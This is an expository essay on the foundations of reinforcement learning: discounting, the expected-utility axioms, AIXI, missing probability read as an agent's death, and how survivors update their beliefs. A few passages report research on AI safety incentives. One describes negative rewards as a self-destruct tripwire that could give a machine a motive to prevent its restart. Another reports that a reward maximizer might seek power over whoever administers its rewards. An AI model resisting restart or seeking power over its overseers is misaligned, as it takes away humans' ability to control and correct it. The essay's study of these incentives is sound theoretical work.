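# Rational decision-making when the assumptions of reinforcement learning fail

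## The standard model of a learning agent and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what happens, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go and Atari games and to steer balloons in the stratosphere. The mathematics behind these programs also serves as a theory of rational choice, since it defines the best course of action for an agent with a given aim and given uncertainty. The theory assumes, for example, that the interaction never ends and that no mistake is final. When an assumption fails, the action it ranks best may be absurd, or no best action may exist. We then have to ask which principle of rational choice is at fault and whether a better one can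 replace it.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$, and the reward function gives the number the agent receives for that transition.

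The Markov assumption is a strong simplification under which the current state and action contain everything relevant to the next state and reward, so the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there. A chess position nearly satisfies this assumption, but a single photograph taken from a moving car does not, because it leaves out the car's speed.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$, with each reward losing weight the later it comes:

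$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If it is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even though the interaction goes on forever. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step, and a refit would stop it for three steps, after which it would earn 2 per step permanently. With $\gamma = 0.9$, leaving the machine alone is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and the refit is worth $0.9^3 \times 2/(1-0.9) = 14.58$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are 2 and 0.5, so leaving the machine alone is better. The two policies have equal value at a discount factor of about 0.79.

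The answer therefore depends on the discount factor, which the facts about the machine do not determine. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the choice as dependent on the problem and values close to 1 as common. A single fixed discount factor may not be enough, however. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a counterexample in which an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. When plausible utilities for a few routes that change paths are added, no three-state MDP with a fixed discount factor reproduces all the utilities. In the paper's worked case, the model gives the low path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

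### When everything may depend on the past

An MDP presupposes that somebody has already found a description of the state that makes the past irrelevant. A more general setting does without one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define a history as the sequence of observations and actions so far. An environment is then a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation after every possible history, and a policy is a rule that gives probabilities for the next action. Both may depend on anything that has happened since the first step. The value of a policy becomes

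$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \, E^{\pi}[r_t]$$

where the weights $\gamma_t$ can be any non-negative numbers with a finite sum. The constant discount factor of an MDP is the special case $\gamma_t = \gamma^{t-1}$.

This generality makes learning harder, because the history keeps growing and the agent never faces the same situation twice. It can learn only if its hypotheses relate new situations to old ones.

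### Why maximize an expected value?

Both models tell the agent to maximize the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. The expected utilities are 5 and $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The advice therefore depends on the distances between utilities, and a defender of the rule has to explain where these distances come from and why the agent should choose by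 the average rather than, say, the worst case.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer in the 1940s. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, a lottery being any set of outcomes with probabilities attached. Write $A \succsim B$ if the agent finds $A$ at least as good as $B$, and $pA + (1-p)B$ for a lottery that leads to $A$ with probability $p$ and to $B$ otherwise. The four axioms are:

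- Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both if the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Independence: $A \succsim B$ holds exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for every $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then for some $p$ the agent is indifferent between $B$ and $pA + (1-p)C$.

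The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. The function is unique except for the choice of its zero and its unit, like a temperature scale. The continuity axiom makes the distances between utilities measurable, because it guarantees that the agent is indifferent between an intermediate option and some lottery over a better and a worse one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 0.75.

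So anyone who accepts the axioms must accept expected utility, and the dispute is about the axioms. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers $B$ to $A$, $C$ to $B$ and $A$ to $C$ will trade $A$ for $B$, trade $B$ for $C$, and then pay a little to trade $C$ for $A$, ending up with the original item and less money. Completeness has weaker support. It is far from clear that a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers do not think rationality requires completeness.

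The theorem also assigns utility to whole outcomes, which for a learning agent are whole histories, so it does not by itself provide a reward at each step. Bowling and colleagues show that one can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it causes, but this reward may depend on the entire history before it. Ensuring that the reward depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom.

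### AIXI

An agent that knows the environment's probabilities only has to calculate. One that does not know them needs a way to weigh hypotheses, and the most ambitious proposal is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, discards those that its experience contradicts, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under what is left. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the definition in one line. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

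$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[\, \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and $q$ is a program that takes the agent's actions $a_{1:m}$, from the first step to the last, as input and outputs $e_{1:m}$, where each $e_t$ consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The last sum runs over all programs that would produce exactly the given observations and rewards. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so adding ten bits divides the weight by 1,024. The agent learns only by excluding programs from the sum when their output disagrees with what has already happened. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating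 maxima and sums cover the remaining steps to the end of the agent's life, with a maximum where the agent chooses and a weighted average where the environment responds.

Later versions of AIXI replace the fixed lifetime with discounting. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) writes AIXI's beliefs as a mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)} \nu$ over environments $\nu$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. Some of these programs eventually stop producing output, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to the next observation can add up to less than one. The missing probability is called the semimeasure loss.

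No computer can run AIXI exactly. A program can approximate its choices ever more closely, but there is no general way to tell when the approximation is good enough. A scaled-down version nevertheless learned tic-tac-toe, a small form of poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, though other agents may do better in particular environments. This nearly restates AIXI's definition, and it is only as convincing as the choice of weights. AIXI matters here because it doesn't assume Markov states or an unchanging environment, so any problems it still has must come from something more basic than those two assumptions.

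### Nine assumptions

The most basic of these assumptions is that the interaction goes on forever, or at least until a date fixed in advance. Neither is true of a robot. Hutter remarks that an AIXI robot without a teacher would at first run out of battery. MDPs often represent an ending as a final state that repeats forever with reward 0, which assumes without argument that being switched off has a value of 0.

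Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. Genewein and colleagues note that the trade-off between near and distant rewards in such a task has no unique solution, so someone has to choose a scheme. The choice is uncomfortable for a store of nuclear waste, because a discount factor of 0.95 per year makes a leak a century from now count for about 0.6 per cent as much as a leak today.

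The theory also assumes that the agent receives a reward at each step and that the sum of these rewards expresses the goal. This causes no trouble in chess, where the reward can be 0 until the game ends and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It is less clear what reward to give a delivery firm's vehicle at each step if the firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the risk of a serious accident below some limit.

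An expected reward is an average over many possible courses of events, but an agent lives through only one. Rewards are ergodic if one agent's average over time equals the average over many agents. The two averages differ for an investor who stakes their whole fortune on one venture after another, because a few enormous winners can raise the average across investors while nearly all of them go broke.

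Learning by trial and error also requires that the agent can survive its errors. In Atari games it can, because the game restarts. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object that the world outside the laboratory has no such reset, and a self-driving car cannot undo a fatal crash. They too call the usual assumption "ergodicity", but they use the word for conditions such as the agent being able to reach any state from any other.

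Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI satisfies it if the world is computable, but AIXI itself is incomputable. Any agent that runs on a real computer is far smaller than the economy or the weather it has to predict, so all its hypotheses about them are false.

The standard model also assumes that the environment can react to the agent's actions, but not to the policy that produces them. In the history-based setting, the environment can react to everything the agent has ever done, but the same restriction applies. An insurer who inspects a self-driving car's software violates this assumption, because the premium can depend on what the car would do in an emergency that never happens. The extreme case is Newcomb's problem, known from philosophy, in which a predictor arranges the prizes according to a forecast of the agent's choice.

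Both models also separate the agent from the environment, which affects the agent only through observations and rewards. But a real program runs on a machine inside the world, and a power cut or a faulty memory chip can change how it chooses. AIXI also can't consider any hypothesis that contains AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not.

Lastly, the agent starts with a complete list of possibilities. It may not know which state it is in or which program generates its world, but every candidate is on its list. By contrast, the chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 worried about fire and poison but did not consider damage to the ozone layer, so they never assigned it even a low probability.

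### Doubts within the field

Reinforcement learning researchers have begun to question this framework. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) identifies three habits in the field. First, researchers have an agreed model of the environment, the MDP, but none of the agent. Second, they treat learning as a search that stops once it has found a solution, a view the MDP encourages because every MDP has an optimal policy to find. Third, they assume that a reward signal can express any goal. Abel et al. doubt this because happiness and justice may not be comparable and because people's attitudes to risk often violate the independence axiom. They would drop the first two habits and keep the third with reservations. The paper calls for work on a general model of agents but does not offer one.

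Bowling and Elelimy propose a different standard of success. An agent does well if systematically changing its policy in the situations it encountered would have gained it almost nothing on average. This standard requires no assumptions about the environment, but they concede that it cannot rank two agents, since each creates its own series of situations. It is also lenient towards disaster, because once an agent has fallen into a trap it cannot escape, every other policy would do just as badly from there.

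Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, reply to the three dogmas from evolutionary theory. They take adaptation to be, in large part, a search without an objective, in which organisms spread into new niches and need only be good enough to survive. They trace agency back to chemistry, to pairs of processes that would each stop alone but keep each other going. Two of their objections concern the axioms. They argue that completeness fails because no common ranking exists for organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers. This seems too quick, because the axiom concerns one agent's preferences among its own prospects. A bare test of survival does order those prospects, ranking the viable above the rest, with indifference within each class.

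Their case against independence is stronger. An animal may want as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death within a limit, and its best policy may be to forage on a randomly chosen half of occasions. Mixing a safe option into a plan that is too dangerous can bring the plan's risk within the limit. This can reverse the animal's preference, which independence forbids.

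## An interaction that can end: AIXI and the probability of death

In the standard model, an observation and a reward follow every action. AIXI's beliefs, however, can leave some probability that nothing comes back. This missing probability arose as a by-product of the theory of computation, but it must be interpreted before anyone can calculate AIXI's expected reward. It is usually interpreted as a probability of death. AIXI's attitude to death then depends on where its designers put the zero of the reward scale, which ought not to matter.

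### Why some of the probability is missing

Some of the programs that serve as AIXI's hypotheses eventually stop producing output, either because they halt or because they get stuck in a loop that prints nothing. These programs can't simply be discarded because, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, no algorithm can identify them. A program that has run for a million steps without printing may print on the next step, or never. A general test would solve the halting problem, which means determining whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

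AIXI therefore has to keep the defective programs in its mixture. One can approximate the mixture by running all the programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to a prediction once the program has printed it. The estimates only rise, but their total may level off below one, and no one can establish at any stage that the missing probability will never be added.

A function that assigns probabilities in this way is a semimeasure. An ordinary probability distribution gives a sequence $x$ exactly as much probability as all its one-step continuations together. A semimeasure $\nu$ may give the continuations less:

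$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{y} \nu(xy)$$

In a small example from Wyeth and Hutter, the symbols are the digits 0 and 1. The empty sequence has probability 1, and every sequence of $n$ digits has probability $2^{-n-1}$. The first digit is then 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so half of the probability is missing at the first digit. Nothing more goes missing after that. For an agent with history $h$ that takes action $a$, the semimeasure loss is

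$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)$$

where the sum runs over every observation and reward $e$ that could come next.

### Missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes interpreting this loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, meaning that it will observe nothing more and take no further action. This interpretation fits the formalism well. If no observation arrives, the agent's policy has no new history to apply to, so the interaction stops. Any sequence of death probabilities, one for each step, corresponds to some semimeasure.

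Wyeth and Hutter prove that the reading is also consistent. For every semimeasure, exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences has a probability of stopping right after $x$ equal to the loss at $x$. In the example with the digits, this distribution gives a one-half chance of no digits and a one-half chance of an endless series of fair coin tosses. This doesn't prove that the reading is true, and Wyeth, in *AIXI with general utility functions*, considers it insufficiently justified and would rather treat the loss as ignorance.

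The more familiar model of an ending is the permanent final state of an MDP, with some reward $r^d$ at every step. Martin and colleagues prove that for an agent that maximizes expected reward, semimeasure loss is equivalent to moving into such a state with $r^d = 0$. The proof only needs the value formula for histories, with the expectation written out. Write $\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the history $h_{1:t}$ in environment $\nu$. Then

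$$V^{\pi}_{\nu} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \sum_{h_{1:t}} r_t \, \nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})$$

Every term in the sum is a reward multiplied by the probability of receiving it. Assigning the missing probability to the permanent state adds new terms, but each contains the factor $r^d = 0$, so the value of every policy stays the same. An agent that dies keeps the reward it has already collected and gets nothing more.

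It follows that AIXI can take account of death without any explicit concept of it, and that it behaves as if death had a reward of 0. No designer chose that number, and it appears nowhere in the agent's program.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment is a simple case in which the agent can choose how much risk to take by picking between two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so the first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on.

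An agent that always chooses action 1 collects

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 1 = 1$$

An agent that always chooses action 2 receives the reward at step $t$ only if it has survived $t$ gambles, which has probability $2^{-t}$. Its value is

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = 2 \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 4^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

So the safe action is better. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes them to −2 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. Action 2 still gives 1 more than action 1, and the risks are unchanged. But always choosing action 1 is now worth −2, while always choosing action 2 is worth $-1 \times 1/3 = -1/3$. The agent now prefers to risk death, because every step it survives brings a negative reward.

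If the interaction could never end, the shift would be harmless. The weights add up to 1, so every policy would lose exactly 3 and the order would stay the same. In the perilous environment, the agent that always chooses action 1 still loses 3, but the agent that always chooses action 2 loses only 1, because on average it lives through only a third of the total weight. The values for several shifts are:

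| Change to both rewards | Rewards of actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 and 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

The preference reverses at a shift of −0.5, when both rewards are still positive. A shift can therefore make an agent risk death even though it gains from every step it lives, because a safe step is worth too little compared with a risky one. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never reverses the preference, because it leaves zero unchanged.

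This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which lets us add a constant to the utility of whole histories, but not to the reward at each step. Subtracting 3 from each reward lowers the total for a long history more than for a short one, so it changes the agent's preferences. People often treat rewards as if only the differences between them mattered, which is a mistake here.

Martin and colleagues prove two general results about an agent that knows the true environment, receives bounded rewards, and has at least one available action with a value other than 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it will take such an action whenever there is one. The theorems do not cover actions that might cause death but are not certain to, where the agent has to weigh the odds, as in the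 perilous environment.

They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. A machine that prefers its own end would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, rather than go on improving itself beyond human control. Unlike earlier proposals for such a "tripwire", this one needs no explicit list of forbidden behaviour that a clever machine might find a way around. But they concede that a machine bent on destroying itself would also be dangerous. The safety device also requires the machine to regard being switched off as a real end. If it expects its operators to restart it, switching itself off only pauses its negative rewards, and it has a motive to prevent the restart.

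### Is zero the right value for an ending?

Ordinary learning programs use the same zero. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates the value of an action as the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on teaching cars to drive fast, writes out the usual target for this estimate when a collision ends the episode:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1 - c_t)\,\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

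Here $Q$ is the current estimate and $c_t$ is 1 if the car collides and 0 otherwise. After a collision the second term vanishes, so everything afterward counts as 0. If the designer penalizes the car one point for every second on the track and adds no penalty for a crash, the car minimizes its total penalty by crashing immediately.

The problem is worse when the program has to learn its rewards by watching an expert, because then nobody chooses the sign of the rewards to account for episodes that can end early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a test with three states. The program can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode early. In one version every reward is +1, and in the other every reward is −1. A program that has learned negative rewards for all states ends the episode early in both versions, so it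 does well in the second and badly in the first. This can mislead researchers, because such a program looks skilful on any task where stopping early is right.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two errors survival bias, where positive rewards lead a program to delay finishing a task, and termination bias, where negative rewards lead it to end the task quickly. In the paper's experiments, a well-known imitation method with negative rewards failed to learn when an episode could end in several ways. An earlier remedy was to also learn a reward for the permanent state instead of leaving it at 0.

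People's stated preferences may not show whether ending an episode is desirable either. A common method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour, asks which they prefer, and infers rewards from the answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a version in which adding a constant to every value the program learns doesn't change how well those values fit the answers. If episodes vary in length, that arbitrary constant can determine whether ending one is desirable. The paper fixes the constant by adding the permanent state to the data with a reward of 0.

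But this assumes that the people who answered also assigned a value of 0 to the time after the ending. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) acknowledges that they may not have. If a robot that finishes one job can start another, its owner may value an early finish for that reason, and a reward of 0 after the ending omits that value.

Assigning death a value of zero is easiest to defend when rewards count something produced. If a courier robot earns 1 point for each parcel delivered and breaks down after forty parcels, its total should be 40. Zero is much harder to defend when rewards measure how good or bad each moment is. David Hume, whom Martin and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, held that age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than annihilation. An agent can never reach that judgement if its rewards all lie between 0 and 1, or the opposite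 judgement if they all lie between −1 and 0. The choice of scale therefore settles in advance whether the agent can judge life to be worse than death, even though it looks like a matter of notation.

The repair is to include the permanent state explicitly and choose its reward. If that reward shifts along with the others, the reversal disappears. In the perilous environment with 3 subtracted, an agent that always chooses action 2 then gets −3 per step after its death, so its value is $2/3 - 3 = -7/3$. This is worse than −2, as it should be. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI goes further by allowing a separate utility for every finite history, so that ending after a finished task can be worth more than ending halfway through it. Both repairs require the designer to decide how good or bad an ending is, which the standard formula sets implicitly.

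Adding a constant to every reward can cause problems in practice even where it should make no difference in theory. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to all rewards, or subtracted 100, in simulated robot tasks that do not end. The change did not affect algorithms that subtract a running estimate of the average reward, and the paper recommends this correction when rewards have a large offset. In a task that can end, however, the same correction would make being dead as good as an average step of life, which is no better justified than giving death a reward of zero on the original scale.

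### What a survivor learns

So far the agent has known how dangerous its actions are. AIXI has to learn this from experience, but it never experiences its own death, the one event that would prove an action fatal.

Suppose an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses. On one, it has a 10 per cent risk of dying at each step. On the other, it has no risk. The probability of surviving 20 steps is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second. By Bayes' rule, a survivor's belief in the risky hypothesis is

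$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.12}{0.5 \times 0.12 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.11$$

The agent now estimates the risk of the next step at about 1 per cent, but if the risky hypothesis is true, the risk is still 10 per cent.

Martin and colleagues turn this into general theorems. They call an environment safe if it never loses any probability, and risky otherwise. Every risky environment has a safe twin, in which the agent never dies and the possible observations keep their relative probabilities. To construct the twin, they divide the probability of each observation by the sum of those probabilities. If the risky environment gives two observations 45 per cent each and death 10 per cent, its twin gives the two observations 50 per cent each.

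Three results follow, all on the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses:

- If the true environment is computable and safe, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero with probability 1.
- If the true environment is risky and its safe twin is also among the hypotheses, then the agent's belief in the truth, relative to its belief in the twin, never rises. Each step the agent survives multiplies the ratio by one minus the risk of that step.
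- If the true environment is computable and risky, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, for the actions it actually takes, again goes to zero.

The first two results hold for any agent that mixes hypotheses as AIXI does, but the third depends on AIXI's particular weights. The third also concerns only the long run, and an agent in a risky environment may not survive that long. At a constant risk of 10 per cent per step, only about one agent in 38,000 survives to step 100. The second result matters more in practice because it applies from the first step.

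The third result covers only the actions the agent takes, so AIXI can still believe that other actions may kill it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps. As long as it takes the safe action, the true environment and its safe twin make identical predictions, so nothing that happens can favour the twin. AIXI continues to believe, correctly, that the jump may be fatal, because an agent loses such a belief only by taking the action and surviving.

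Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the perilous environment and 10 per cent to an otherwise identical one in which action 2 gives a reward of 2 with no danger. Always choosing action 2 is worth $0.9 \times 2/3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$, so the agent chooses action 1, which is worth 1, and its beliefs never change. Now suppose a fault makes it take action 2 twice, and it survives both times by luck. Its belief in the danger falls to 69 per cent, and always choosing action 2 from then on is worth about 1.08. The agent now prefers the risky action it previously avoided, although it followed Bayes' rule throughout.

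### Should survivors be reassured?

It is tempting to conclude that survivors should ignore their own survival, since they could not have observed anything else. The same question arises for humanity, which has never seen in its own past an asteroid or an eruption that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on the historical record are therefore too low. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption has a one-half chance of occurring in a certain period, and humanity has a one-tenth chance of surviving it. Given that we exist, the probability that the eruption took place is

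$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{11}$$

The true chance, 1/2, is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier, and according to the paper, estimates from the historical record deserve no confidence for events that nobody could survive.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself. If eruptions were frequent, survivors would indeed see unusually few of them in their past, but there would probably be no survivors. The fact that life has lasted this long is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so over a long record the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

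A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose life survived eleven periods with one eruption, and compare a true eruption rate of 1/2 per period with a rate of 1/11. Survival through all eleven periods is about 280 times as probable at the lower rate. Given survival, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as probable at the higher rate. Together, these two factors favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, exactly the ratio obtained by treating the eruptions as coin tosses and ignoring that some of them kill.

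Thomas also explains why the opposite view is tempting. Someone who fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. But if they know that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. The net could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that cannot be what makes the evidence worthless in the first. It matters instead whether we can learn something about the pond from how the evidence came about. Thomas argues that the existence of a late generation is evidence about the risks that earlier generations faced.

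In another case, an observer on Mars, whose own existence was never at stake, studies the Earth's record. The Martian can clearly take the Earth's long survival as a sign of low risk. An inhabitant of the Earth has the same facts and also knows "I am the one on Earth", but Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate.

One step in the argument is open to dispute. If someone knows all the general facts about the world but not who they are, learning their identity should make them favour worlds with fewer people, since they were more likely to turn out to be this particular person in such worlds. Deadly eruptions affect how many people there are, so if this person's beliefs match the known chances before they learn who they are, they will not match afterwards, and vice versa. Thomas requires the match in ordinary situations, where people know who they are, and accepts whatever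 this implies for people who do not. That seems reasonable, but other philosophers who work on such problems would resolve the conflict differently.

On Thomas's view, the agent that survived 20 steps is right to lower its estimate. If 2,000 such agents start out, half in risky environments and half in safe ones, about 122 of the first thousand and all of the second are alive after 20 steps. Of these 1,122 survivors, 11 per cent are in danger, which matches each survivor's estimate. Before the first step, the agent gave itself a 5 per cent chance of dying on that step. If it could have learned of its death, its belief that the environment was risky would have risen to 100 per cent; when it survived, that belief fell to 47.4 per cent. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 50 per cent, so the evidence is not biased towards safety and appears to be only because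 an agent that dies cannot update its belief.

This defence works only for an agent whose beliefs start from sensible odds. The 122 agents in danger started with the wrong odds, and they cannot discover their error by living longer, because every further step they survive makes them more confident. They would need evidence that does not depend on their own survival, such as the deaths of other agents. Ćirković and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence for asteroids, where one can survey the objects that cross the Earth's orbit instead of counting old craters. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about the agent's weaknesses, gives the example of a robot that a trainer teaches to keep away from cliffs by punishing it whenever it goes near one. This method fails for a robot that rescues mountaineers, because it has to work at the edge, where its first wrong step could destroy it before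 the trainer could correct it.

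## Beliefs that stop predicting: death or ignorance

The standard formula adds up rewards, so it treats AIXI's missing probability as death with a reward of 0. A history that ends after forty steps is then worth the sum of its forty rewards. But many goals don't assign a reward at each step. Suppose an agent builds a bridge, and its utility is 1 if the bridge is still standing after ten years and 0 otherwise. If one of the agent's hypotheses predicts only the first six years, there are no rewards to add up, so someone has to decide what this partial history is worth.

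Wyeth and Hutter face this question because they replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function over histories. Part of their motive is safety. An agent that maximizes a reward signal would arguably try to gain power over the people who administer it, whatever form the rewards take, so they want designers to be able to specify the goal itself. Earlier researchers had proposed particular goals, such as Laurent Orseau's "knowledge-seeking" agents, which explore because they value surprise. In the general version, $u$ gives a number to every history, finite or infinite, and the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is

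$$V^{\pi}_{\nu,u} = \int u \, dP_{\nu^\pi}$$

Here $P_{\nu^\pi}$ is the distribution over finite and infinite histories in which semimeasure loss is the chance that the history stops. The integral is the expected utility under this distribution. AIXI chooses the policy with the highest value under its mixture $\xi$. Such a policy exists if $u$ is continuous, which roughly means that very late events have very little effect on utility. If $u$ is the discounted sum of the rewards in a history, the formula gives the standard value.

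### Two readings of a silent hypothesis

The formula treats the missing probability as a real chance that the history ends. This makes sense if each hypothesis literally describes how the world produces observations, because the interaction then stops when the program stops. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adopts this reading and assigns the missing probability to an extra symbol that marks the end of the sequence.

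The missing probability could also be a defect in the hypothesis. If a weather program crashes while computing Thursday's forecast, the crash is not a reason to think Thursday won't come. On this reading, AIXI's mixture is a practical way to pool many predictors, none of which has to be true, and when a program stops printing, the agent is left ignorant of what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter consider this reading equally natural.

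If we interpret beliefs that stop predicting as death, histories can end, so the designer must assign a utility to every possible ending. If we interpret them as ignorance, histories don't end and only infinite histories need a utility, but the agent no longer has a single probability distribution over them.

### Beliefs as a set of distributions

The theory of imprecise probability represents such beliefs by a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set contains its boundary. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. A set with one member represents an ordinary probabilistic belief, and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance. Infra-Bayesian agents, which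 plan for the worst case while they learn, also use credal sets, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines them the same way.

A semimeasure $\nu$ determines a credal set called its core, which contains every probability distribution $p$ with $p(A) \ge \nu(A)$ for all events $A$. Each member keeps the probabilities that $\nu$ assigns and distributes the missing probability among the possible continuations. In the earlier digit example, 0 and 1 each had probability 1/4 as the first digit, and the other half was missing. A member of the core can give all, some or none of that missing half to sequences that start with 1, so the probability that the first digit is 1 can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

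### The Choquet integral

An agent with a credal set has a range of expected utilities for each policy. Wyeth and Hutter reduce the range to one number with an integral that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. If utilities are never negative, it is

$$\oint u \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db$$

The integral adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that utility is at least $b$. With ordinary probabilities, this gives the expected value. If utility is 1 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, it is certain to reach every level up to 1 and has a 0.7 chance of reaching the levels between 1 and 2, so the integral is $1 + 0.7 = 1.7$. With a semimeasure, missing probability counts towards a level only if every possible continuation reaches that level. A bet that pays 1 if the first digit is 1 is then worth 1/4. For negative utilities, the definition has a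 second term, $\int_{-\infty}^0 [\nu(u \ge b) - 1]\, db$.

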